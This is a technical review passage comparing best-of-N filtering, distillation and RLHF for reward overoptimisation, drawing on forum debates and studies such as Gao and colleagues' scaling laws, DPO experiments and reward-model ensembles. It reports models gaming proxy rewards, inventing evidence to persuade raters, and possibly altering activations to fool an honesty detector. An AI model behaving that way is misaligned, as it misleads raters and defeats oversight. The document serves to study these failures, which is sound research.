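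Suppose a reference model cites a source in half of its answers to medical questions. Of the answers with a citation, 70% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest, so 55% are correct overall. Raters like citations, and if we keep only the answers that have them, 70% are correct. Reinforcement learning might instead teach the model to add a citation to whatever it was going to say. Raters would then like every answer, but only 55% would be correct.

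Filtering improves substance only to the extent that appearance and substance are correlated in the reference model's own text, and that correlation can be weak. For example, the reading-comprehension model that Wen and colleagues trained was already inventing evidence before RLHF.

### How a proxy fails under selection and under intervention

The commenters put the difference in terms of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can spoil its relation to the goal:

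- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. If quality and noise are independent and vary equally, an answer that scores three points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. Selection still helps, but less than the score suggests.
- **Extremal.** The relation between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range and changes at extreme values, where nobody had observed it.
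- **Causal.** Someone acts to raise the proxy and bypasses whatever tied it to the goal. Students with high test scores usually know the subject, but coaching them in test technique raises the scores without teaching them the subject.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that selecting among existing cases can cause regressional and extremal errors but not causal ones, which require an intervention. In these terms, davidad blamed RLHF for causal Goodhart and expected regressional errors under either method. But Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected filtering to have the stronger extremal problem, because it has to find more and more extreme samples, whereas reinforcement learning can reach a high score by changing how the model produces answers. He also doubted that causal and extremal errors are cleanly distinct.

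### A model made of three parts

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which reinforcement learning does worse. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. They produce normally distributed outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, which the model combines using weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that are never negative and add up to one:

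$$\text{truth} = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad \text{persuasiveness} = \alpha a + \gamma c$$

(This $\beta$ is a weight, not the KL coefficient.) Raters can measure only persuasiveness. Because $a$ contributes to both scores, a more persuasive output is also truer on average. With standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_C$, each extra point of persuasiveness brings this much extra truth:

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sigma_A^2}{\alpha^2\sigma_A^2+\gamma^2\sigma_C^2}$$

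In this example, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and leaves the submodules unchanged. Without a KL penalty, it puts all the weight on either A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average.

In a numerical example, all three submodules have equal weight and a standard deviation of 1. A and B each average 1, and C averages 2.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
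| Original model | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 2.0 | 0 |

At the same persuasiveness, filtering nearly doubles the truth score and reinforcement learning reduces it to zero. But this result depends on C being more persuasive than A. If A instead averages 2 and C averages 1, reinforcement learning puts all the weight on A and reaches a truth score of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for best-of-36. The example shows that the two methods can give different results, but not that either is better in general.

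Marks himself doubted that the example captured the overoptimisation seen in real RLHF, because best-of-N overoptimises too and the example doesn't explain why. He also pointed out that filtering can be uncompetitive. If C averaged 4, matching reinforcement learning's persuasiveness would take more than a million samples per answer. He did take from the example the distinction that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the model causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what correlates with them.

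Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF, objected that the example assumes its conclusion. Its weights must add up to one, so the model cannot become both truer and more persuasive on average, while filtering can draw many samples and keep those that happen to be both. He and Marks agreed that the part they trusted least was the assumption that a model's abilities compete for a fixed amount of influence.

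### Moving an average, or picking the best of a thousand

In Erik Jenner's example, an answer's score $X$ and its quality $Y$ are both normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average $X$ of 3.24 and an average $Y$ of 1.62. Training can instead change the distribution so that a single answer has an average $X$ of 3.24. If it shifts only the average of $X$, the average of $Y$ stays at 0.

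Jenner claimed that updating a model's parameters can destroy a correlation that picking among samples cannot, though he was unsure which changes RLHF makes. He imagined a model with partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings, where training reinforces one and not the other. He became much less sure of this after considering the KL penalty.

Buck had raised the KL penalty in his reply to davidad. With this penalty, the ideal RLHF policy is the reference model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and he did not see why that should cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-N. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this policy as the posterior that results from updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence, the exponentiated reward. It treats filtering as another way of sampling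 from such a posterior. For instance, if developers discard every answer that contains a swear word, the remaining answers keep their relative odds.

In Jenner's example, the KL penalty restores the correlation. Moving the average of $X$ by 3.24 and leaving $Y$ alone requires a KL divergence of 7.0 nats from the reference model. Moving the average of $Y$ by 1.62 as well reduces this to 5.3 nats, because high scores usually accompany high quality under the reference model. The ideal policy with $\beta=0.31$ moves both averages by these amounts. In the medical example, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every answer with a citation by the same factor, so 70% of those answers remain correct.

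This answers davidad's third step for ideal RLHF, but less fully for RLHF as developers run it. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that researchers rewarded, without a KL penalty, for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, yet the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Practical methods lie between this case and the ideal. In the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO drifted further from the reference model than its scores required, and unnecessary drift leaves room for the kind of change Jenner described.

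Davidad said he had mistaken the KL penalty for PPO's limit on step size, and now felt slightly better about RLHF, "but not much". He argued that a weak penalty would not protect the correlations, a strong one would stop the model from learning, and gradient descent might collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty took effect. LawrenceC, another commenter, replied that developers could increase the penalty, and that filtering for a very high score involves the same trade-off.

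Buck also cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar under both methods. Davidad replied that he was concerned about a different gap, the one between a rater's click and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time to consider one answer.

### One wildly overrated sentence

LawrenceC thought Buck's comparison held only if the reward model made no huge upward errors. He imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one flawed sentence with a score of 100,000. We assume the reference model is equally likely to write any of them.

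| Method | Average score of the ordinary sentences it gives | Chance of the flawed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 1 in a million |
| Best-of-100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ideal RLHF, β = 20,000 | 50.04 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Ideal RLHF, β = 7,000 | 50.12 | 61% |
| Ideal RLHF, β = 1 | 99 | Almost 100% |
| Twenty perfect rounds of best-of-2 | Almost 100 | 65% |

Best-of-100 makes the flawed sentence at most a hundred times as likely. Under ideal RLHF, any penalty weak enough to noticeably improve the ordinary sentences also lets the model produce the flawed sentence most of the time.

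This is the clearest case for filtering in the exchange, but developers can easily fix the problem by capping all scores at 100. Ideal RLHF with $\beta=1$ then matches best-of-100 on both counts.

Repeated distillation loses most of the advantage because the selection compounds. The first seven of the twenty rounds raise the average for ordinary sentences to 99.2. The other thirteen can raise it by less than a point, but over those rounds the flawed sentence goes from appearing in one answer in 7,800 to appearing in most of them.

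Real students might avoid this because their training sets are finite. With 10,000 winners in the first round, the chance that the flawed sentence appears among them is about 2%. If it doesn't appear, its later frequency depends on how the student generalises from the sentences it was trained on.

### Filtering hard enough to fail

Jenner doubted that filtering would keep the correlations if it had to match a fine-tuned model's score. Suppose score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, as before, but no answer exists outside a circle of radius 3 around the average. Answers with a score of 2 have an average quality of about 0.9. At a score of 2.9, the average is about 0.3. At 3, the only possible answer has a quality of 0. Mild filtering benefits from the correlation, but with enough samples the highest-scoring answer is at the edge, where the shape of the boundary determines its quality.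 This effect is called extremal Goodhart, and it can occur without any intervention.

Davidad thought real answers were unlikely to have such a boundary. He expected some answers to have both the highest possible usefulness and the highest possible approval, although he accepted that other equally approved answers would be useless. Jenner replied that the simplest and most convincing answer might tend to be false, and that raters might prefer it because they feel surer of their judgement.

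Davidad's conclusion requires useful answers to be common among the top-scoring ones, and he gave no evidence that they are. The existence of a perfect answer isn't enough, because filtering returns top-scoring answers in proportion to how often the reference model writes them. If 95% of the top-scoring answers the model writes are false, extreme filtering returns a false answer 95% of the time.

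LawrenceC estimated that best-of-N would need about ten trillion samples to search as far as reinforcement learning, which routinely finds sentences 30 nats or more from what the reference model would normally write. He added that best-of-N would not clearly be safe even with that many samples. Filtering may therefore have a good record partly because searching that far takes so much compute, as Jenner suspected. Distillation reduces the compute needed. Forty-five rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, would move the model about 30 nats from the reference while drawing only 90 samples per prompt.

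LawrenceC also disputed that filtering is the more principled method. He cited a 2015 theorem by Taylor about quantilizers, which choose at random from the top $1/t$ of the reference model's answers. Quantilizers get the highest average score of any method that keeps average harm within $t$ times the reference model's average, for every possible measure of harm. Best-of-N approximates a quantilizer. But KL-penalised reinforcement learning is also optimal against a worst case, in which the true reward may be any function sufficiently close to the proxy. Which guarantee is more useful depends on the kind of error a developer expects.

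### Asking for a rating instead of maximising it

In a forum post that month, Charlie Steiner made a related case for conditioning. Developers using this technique put each text's human rating in front of it, train a model to predict the whole sequence, and then ask the model for text that matches a given rating. Steiner argued that RLHF teaches a model to steer towards favoured text, whereas conditioning teaches it to reproduce the whole range of text that earned the rating. He expected conditioning to preserve more variety, which helps a user choosing among several suggestions.

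The developer can also ask for a good rating that isn't extreme. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are careful, 10% are persuasive inventions and 50% are plain. Raters give five stars to 30% of the careful answers, 60% of the inventions and none of the plain ones. They give four stars to 50% of the careful answers, 20% of the inventions and 10% of the plain ones. A model that has learned these proportions returns an invention a third of the time when prompted for five stars, but only 7% of the time when prompted for four.

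Conditioning still exploits the raters in this example, since a third is more than the original 10%. Steiner accepted this, and he also accepted that conditioning gives the model a harder learning problem and usually performs worse. He limited his claim to current language models. He thought the choice was not clear-cut for systems that act in the world, and he expected that later solutions to the problems both methods share would suit RLHF better than conditioning.

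Commenters on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper disagreed about whether it is worth keeping a model close to human text. One argued that a model should usually give the single answer that looks best, that developers who want variety should reward it directly, and that staying near web text is "more of a hack". Another replied that this assumes people will eventually give good feedback, even on whether a model is telling the truth. If they never can, this commenter argued, staying close to existing text is an important protection against the model exploiting bad feedback.

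Which side is right depends largely on the quality of the reward. Staying close to the reference model mainly reduces performance when the reward is accurate, but when the reward is poor, it preserves whatever honesty human writing contains, along with its errors.

### From filtering to distillation

Unlike filtering, distillation changes the model's weights. That makes it an intervention in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, so it isn't automatically immune to causal Goodhart as filtering is. If a model has partly separate mechanisms for truth and for high ratings, fine-tuning on winners could also strengthen one more than the other.

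Distillation still has an advantage over reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, because the student learns from the winners' text and not only from the fact that they won. In Jenner's example, the winners of best-of-1,000 have high quality as well as high scores. If the student can change both averages, it fits the winners best by raising the score $X$ by 3.24 and the quality $Y$ by 1.62, which preserves the correlation. Unpenalised reinforcement learning optimises only $X$, so its objective gives the model no incentive to change $Y$.

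This works only if the student can represent what it is copying. If training could move only the average of $X$, the best fit to the same winners would raise $X$ by 2.43 and leave $Y$ at 0.

Marks's model has the same limitation. Suppose a student has the three fixed submodules and can adjust only their weights. When fitted to the winners of best-of-36 with the usual imitation loss, it gives A about 62% of the weight, C about 38% and B none. Its average persuasiveness rises from 1.0 to about 1.4, but its average truth score falls from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the winners' truth scores averaged 1.17. No choice of weights can make the two averages add up to more than 2, so the student can't match the winners, whose averages add up to 3.17. It ends up on the same line of possible trade-offs as reinforcement learning but stops earlier.

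Large language models are far more flexible than this student, but nobody knows whether they are flexible enough. Korbak and colleagues warn that the ideal distribution may be one that a language model cannot represent. Marks similarly suspected that the reweighted distribution RLHF aims for could be too strange for fine-tuning to approximate well. The winners' distribution is also a reweighting, so the same doubt applies to distillation.

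A small KL divergence between the winners' distribution and the student's would limit how much can go wrong, but at 0.5 nats their shares of false answers could still differ by up to fifty percentage points. Comparing average scores cannot replace measuring this divergence, because in Jenner's example a model that changed only $X$ could match the winners' score exactly and have none of their quality.

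Davidad made another argument that seems to favour imitation. He thought it valuable to keep some distance between what a model trains on and the question "does this look good?", much as analysts hold back data to test a financial model. Next-token training keeps the score out of the loss, but developers have already used the score to choose the training examples, and Qin and Springenberg's bound shows that fine-tuning on them still pushes the reward up. RogerDearnaley later suggested separating the two further by having developers score only text written by people or a weaker model. A capable model then cannot influence the samples with its own persuasive writing, but developers probably need more feedback, because much of it concerns text unlike the model's own.

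Imitation may have a clearer advantage when the score depends on the model's internal activations. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a detector classifies those activations as honest. Reinforcement learning can change the activations until they fool the detector. A separate student trained only on the selected text gets no direct pressure to do so, even if it ends up writing the same answers. An ordinary reward model reads only the text, so a student that writes the same answers gets the same scores and makes the same errors.

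## Experiments with a simulated true reward

If selection preserves correlations that reinforcement learning breaks, best-of-N should get a higher true reward than reinforcement learning at the same proxy reward. Researchers can test this by using a gold reward model in place of human raters.

The researchers train a smaller proxy on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then track both models' scores as they optimise against the proxy. The proxy makes errors because it is smaller than the gold model and is trained on a limited number of comparisons, not because the researchers plant them.

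### How the gold score rises and falls

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the first systematic study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them, using best-of-N and PPO. They shifted all the scores so that the reference model's answers averaged zero.

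Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of the study's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as $N$ grew.

| N | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
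| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 30 candidates to choose from, the proxy had already passed over the correct answer, a sponge. Scores on a single question jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues fitted them with two formulas. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold scores are

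$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method and each proxy has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ makes the early gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes further optimisation cancel the gain sooner.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to $N=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near $d=0$, because its slope is infinite there.

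Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}N} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Under best-of-N, the gold score falls back to the reference model's level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, compared with 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Suppose the gold score peaks at best-of-16, and a developer distills best-of-16 perfectly and then repeats the process with the same reward model. The second round would leave 67% of the first round's improvement in gold score, and the third would leave almost none.

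Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as proxy size increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and above that, more comparisons raised the gold score. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers than the smaller one, so it gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

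Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels. If training uses $k$ successive reward models, each for an equal share of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single reward model's gold score peaks, using four successive reward models instead would make the improvement 2.4 times as large. They left testing this prediction to future work.

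### Comparing the two methods at the same proxy reward

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-N did, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Best-of-N stays close to the reference model because its divergence grows only with $\log N$. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

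A policy's KL divergence from the reference model can also increase without changing either score. If the policy opened every reply with a greeting that the reference model uses once in a thousand replies, and otherwise wrote as before, its KL divergence would rise by 6.9 nats. Both reward models might give the same scores with or without the greeting. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

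Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike. At first, best-of-N had a higher gold score for the same proxy score, but reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak gold score.

This comparison is the most relevant to whether distilling best-of-N avoids reward hacking, because the weak form of the claim concerns hacking at equal proxy reward. A student that copied best-of-N perfectly would have the same average scores, so the best-of-N curve applies to it too. True reward eventually falls along that curve, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. The weak form holds for mild optimisation, where best-of-N had the smaller gap between proxy and true reward, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward, which counts against the weak form as a general rule.

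The set-up should have favoured best-of-N because PPO ran without a KL penalty, the case in which davidad's argument against reinforcement learning is strongest. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, it had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

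Best-of-N also had an advantage because its candidates came from the same kind of policy that had written the proxy's training pairs. Even so, its gold score eventually fell. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, regressional Goodhart, which davidad expected under filtering, would slow the rise in gold reward but not cause a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failure on unusual answers, which Rohin Shah had predicted for filtering.

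Their evidence comes from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings, although the results looked similar on a second set of prompts. The newer comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues matched trained policies with best-of-N on KL divergence and included no gold score, so it does not show which method gives better answers at the same proxy score.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

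Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the gold score to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, arguing that the highest gold score that optimisation can reach grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

Their theory treats answering a prompt as picking from a pool. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy can use the $M$ comparisons and move up to $K$ nats from a reference model that has no information about the rewards. The theorem says that its average gain in true reward is at most

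$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum comes from the limited information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of $m$ normal draws is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This limit rises so slowly that if $1+2pM$ is 100, a developer would have to raise it to 100 million to double the possible gain.

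Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and an ideal proxy, a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit. This also holds with noisy labels, though the constant then depends on the noise. They recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, this means $N$ should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. In expert iteration, the total selection over all rounds has to stay within $K$.

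The limit applies to every policy, so neither PPO nor imitation can make up for a shortage of comparisons. But the theorem does not prove that the gold score must eventually fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. Optimising a reward model trained in practice may lower it.

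To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, enough for 300,000 pairwise comparisons. Each proxy trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them. The researchers then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for any $N$ they tried, up to 8,192.

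They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which approximates the ideal RLHF policy without training one. It gives each of the 8,192 answers a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold scores that the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule accounts for.

| Proxy and labels | Best-of-N | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, no noise | 0.992 | 0.991 |
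| 1.7 billion parameters, no noise | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion parameters, no noise | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.953 |

The rule fits well, but it is hard to distinguish from similar ones. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the two larger proxies when the labels have no noise. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly does not fit the data in any setting.

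The two methods responded similarly to extra data, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that they behave alike at equal proxy reward. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so their results leave out any errors that PPO training or imperfect distillation would add. Their fits also describe only how the peak gold score grows with data, so two methods with the same growth could still peak at different scores.

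### Overoptimisation without reinforcement learning

Direct preference methods offer another way to find out whether reinforcement learning is to blame, because they do without it. The best known is DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

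This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. The policy generates no answers during training and has no separate reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. In place of a gold model, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

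With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Weakly constrained runs often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. A length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-N formula, fits about equally well. A win rate that rises and then falls is therefore not a sign that a developer used reinforcement learning.

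Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. Two raters compare the first two answers and disagree, and nobody rates the third. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability, whether that is 50% each or one in a million each, with the rest going to the third answer. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences outside the training data.

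Distilling best-of-N leaves less room for this failure. Its loss falls only when the student gives more probability to the winning answers, so moving probability from them to an answer that never won raises the loss. Overoptimisation can also occur in direct preference methods, which use neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model, but this does not show that imitation fails for the same reason.

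### Reward models that check one another

Since both methods exploit the proxy's errors, developers may gain more by improving the proxy than by changing the policy update. For example, they could train several proxies, in the hope that when one overrates an answer, the others will not.

For example, four proxies might give a summary with an invented picnic a score of 3, while a fifth gives it −1. All five give an accurate summary a score of 2. The inaccurate summary wins on average score, by 2.2 to 2. It loses if the developer ranks summaries by their lowest score (−1 to 2) or by their average score minus half the variance (0.9 to 2).

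In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They saw no overoptimisation under best-of-N with either cautious rule, even at $N=12{,}500$. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

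PPO was harder to control than best-of-N. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Best-of-N may have been easier to control because it optimised less hard. It stopped at 8.4 nats, whereas the plots for PPO extend to 150.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version of the same idea that needs less computation because the reward model has three output layers on one shared network. This version also reduced overoptimisation under PPO, though sharing a network may make the ensemble members more likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including averaging the parameters of several reward models.

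Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the same source as their training data. But reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time, and those from the same run scored one another's choices too highly.

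Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better. When the largest proxies were used to rank Reddit summaries, best-of-N with such an ensemble beat the reference model 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and averaged 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the better ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

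Combining the scores differently cannot fix errors of this kind. If all five proxies gave the summary with the invented picnic a score of 3, that summary would win under every rule.

### When the gold model is wrong too

A gold model can also share the proxy's errors. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the pothole answer, selected from 30,000 candidates, a higher score (0.55) than the correct answer, sponge (0.48).

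The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones, so any answer that exploits those mistakes counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They measured how far a reward model diverges from its labels, but not how far the labels diverge from what people want. The misleading arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading test are an example of this second gap, because the readers themselves accepted wrong answers. Davidad was referring to the same gap when he said these experiments did not address his concern.

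Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence that evaluating a policy with a model trained on the same preference data as the proxy rewards can hide reward hacking. They evaluated their policies with a large T5 reward model trained on those data and with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them. The two evaluations mostly agreed, but PaLM 2's showed more hacking under RLHF, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

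If Gao and colleagues' gold model shared errors with its proxies, part of reinforcement learning's higher peak might come from answers that both overrated. Best-of-N would then compare better with reinforcement learning than it does in their curves. To check this, researchers would need careful human ratings of answers from both methods at the same proxy score.

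## Experiments that distil best-of-N

Gao and colleagues measured the gold scores of the best-of-N winners themselves. Their curves apply to a distilled student only if it copies those winners well, and a real student may fall short of them or add errors of its own.

Researchers have tested at least five ways of training such a student. The table starts with methods that rely mostly on imitation and ends with one that relies entirely on policy gradients.

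| Method | How the student learns | Models and tasks | Trained rivals | Measures beyond the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Repeated fine-tuning on the best of K | LLaMA 7B, dialogue | PPO | Other automated metrics |
| SuperHF | Repeated fine-tuning on the best of a batch, plus a KL penalty | LLaMA 7B, question answering | PPO | Second reward model, similarity of answers, GPT-4, standard tests |
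| BoNBoN | Imitation of winners, plus a contrastive loss on the best and worst of up to 8 | Pythia 2.8B, dialogue and Reddit summaries | DPO, IPO | Answer length |
| BOND and J-BOND | Imitation of winners, plus a policy gradient on a rank-based reward | T5, news summaries; Gemma 2B and 7B, dialogue | REINFORCE | Gemini as judge, standard tests |
| Variational best-of-N | PPO on a rank-based reward | GPT-2, film reviews; Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | PPO, DPO, BoNBoN | Larger reward model, for the summaries |

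These experiments could show whether the student reaches the best-of-N distribution, whether it gains more proxy reward per nat than reinforcement learning, and whether it keeps more true reward at the same proxy reward. The weak form of the claim depends on the third question, but the researchers mostly measured the first two.

### How closely the student copies best-of-N

BOND provides the most direct measurements. Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset, using a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. They estimated each summary's quantile as the share of 16 reference summaries that scored no higher. Every 500 steps, they used 32 samples per prompt to estimate the KL divergence between the student and best-of-8 in both directions.

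The experiments compared the imitation loss alone, the policy-gradient loss alone, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture reduced both divergences, whereas each loss alone did poorly on one of them. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as the policy gradient did, and imitation alone raised it less.

Errors in the estimated quantiles matter more at large N, because best-of-N raises each quantile to the power N − 1. Suppose an answer's true quantile is 0.8, but 12 of the 16 reference summaries score no higher than it does, so the estimate is 0.75. Before rescaling, the student's target probability is then 64% of the correct value at N = 8 and only 2% at N = 64. This is one reason Sessa and colleagues prefer repeated rounds with a small N.

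A student with a small divergence from best-of-N can still produce a rare exploit much more often than best-of-N does. If the reference model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers, best-of-8 returns it at most 8 times in 10,000. A student that produced it in 1% of answers, but otherwise matched best-of-8, would have a divergence of only about 0.016 nats. No estimate from 32 samples could reliably detect that difference.

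Plain fine-tuning on winners copied best-of-N poorly in two other studies. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the winners of best-of-8 and saw only a marginal improvement, whereas a perfect copy would have beaten the reference model 89% of the time. Amini and colleagues tried the same approach on film reviews and could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

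A student fine-tuned once on best-of-N winners may show little reward hacking simply because it has learned little from them. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the reference model's loss on winning replies averages 2 nats per token, or 200 nats per reply. A perfect copy of best-of-8 would reduce that loss by exactly its KL divergence from the reference model, which is 1.2 nats by the KL formula. The student therefore has to learn a 0.6% difference amid the ordinary variation in wording.

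Gui and colleagues get more information from the same samples by also using the worst answer. BoNBoN combines the imitation loss with

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{worst}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}})}-c_n\right)^2,\qquad c_n=(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

The constant $c_n$ is what the average difference between the two logarithms would be under best-of-n. It is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. Training on this loss alone let the student make both answers less likely, as long as the worst one fell further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. The imitation loss prevents this by keeping the best answer likely. With both losses and n = 8, the student beat the reference model about 85% of the time on dialogue, roughly the rate for a perfect copy of best-of-6.

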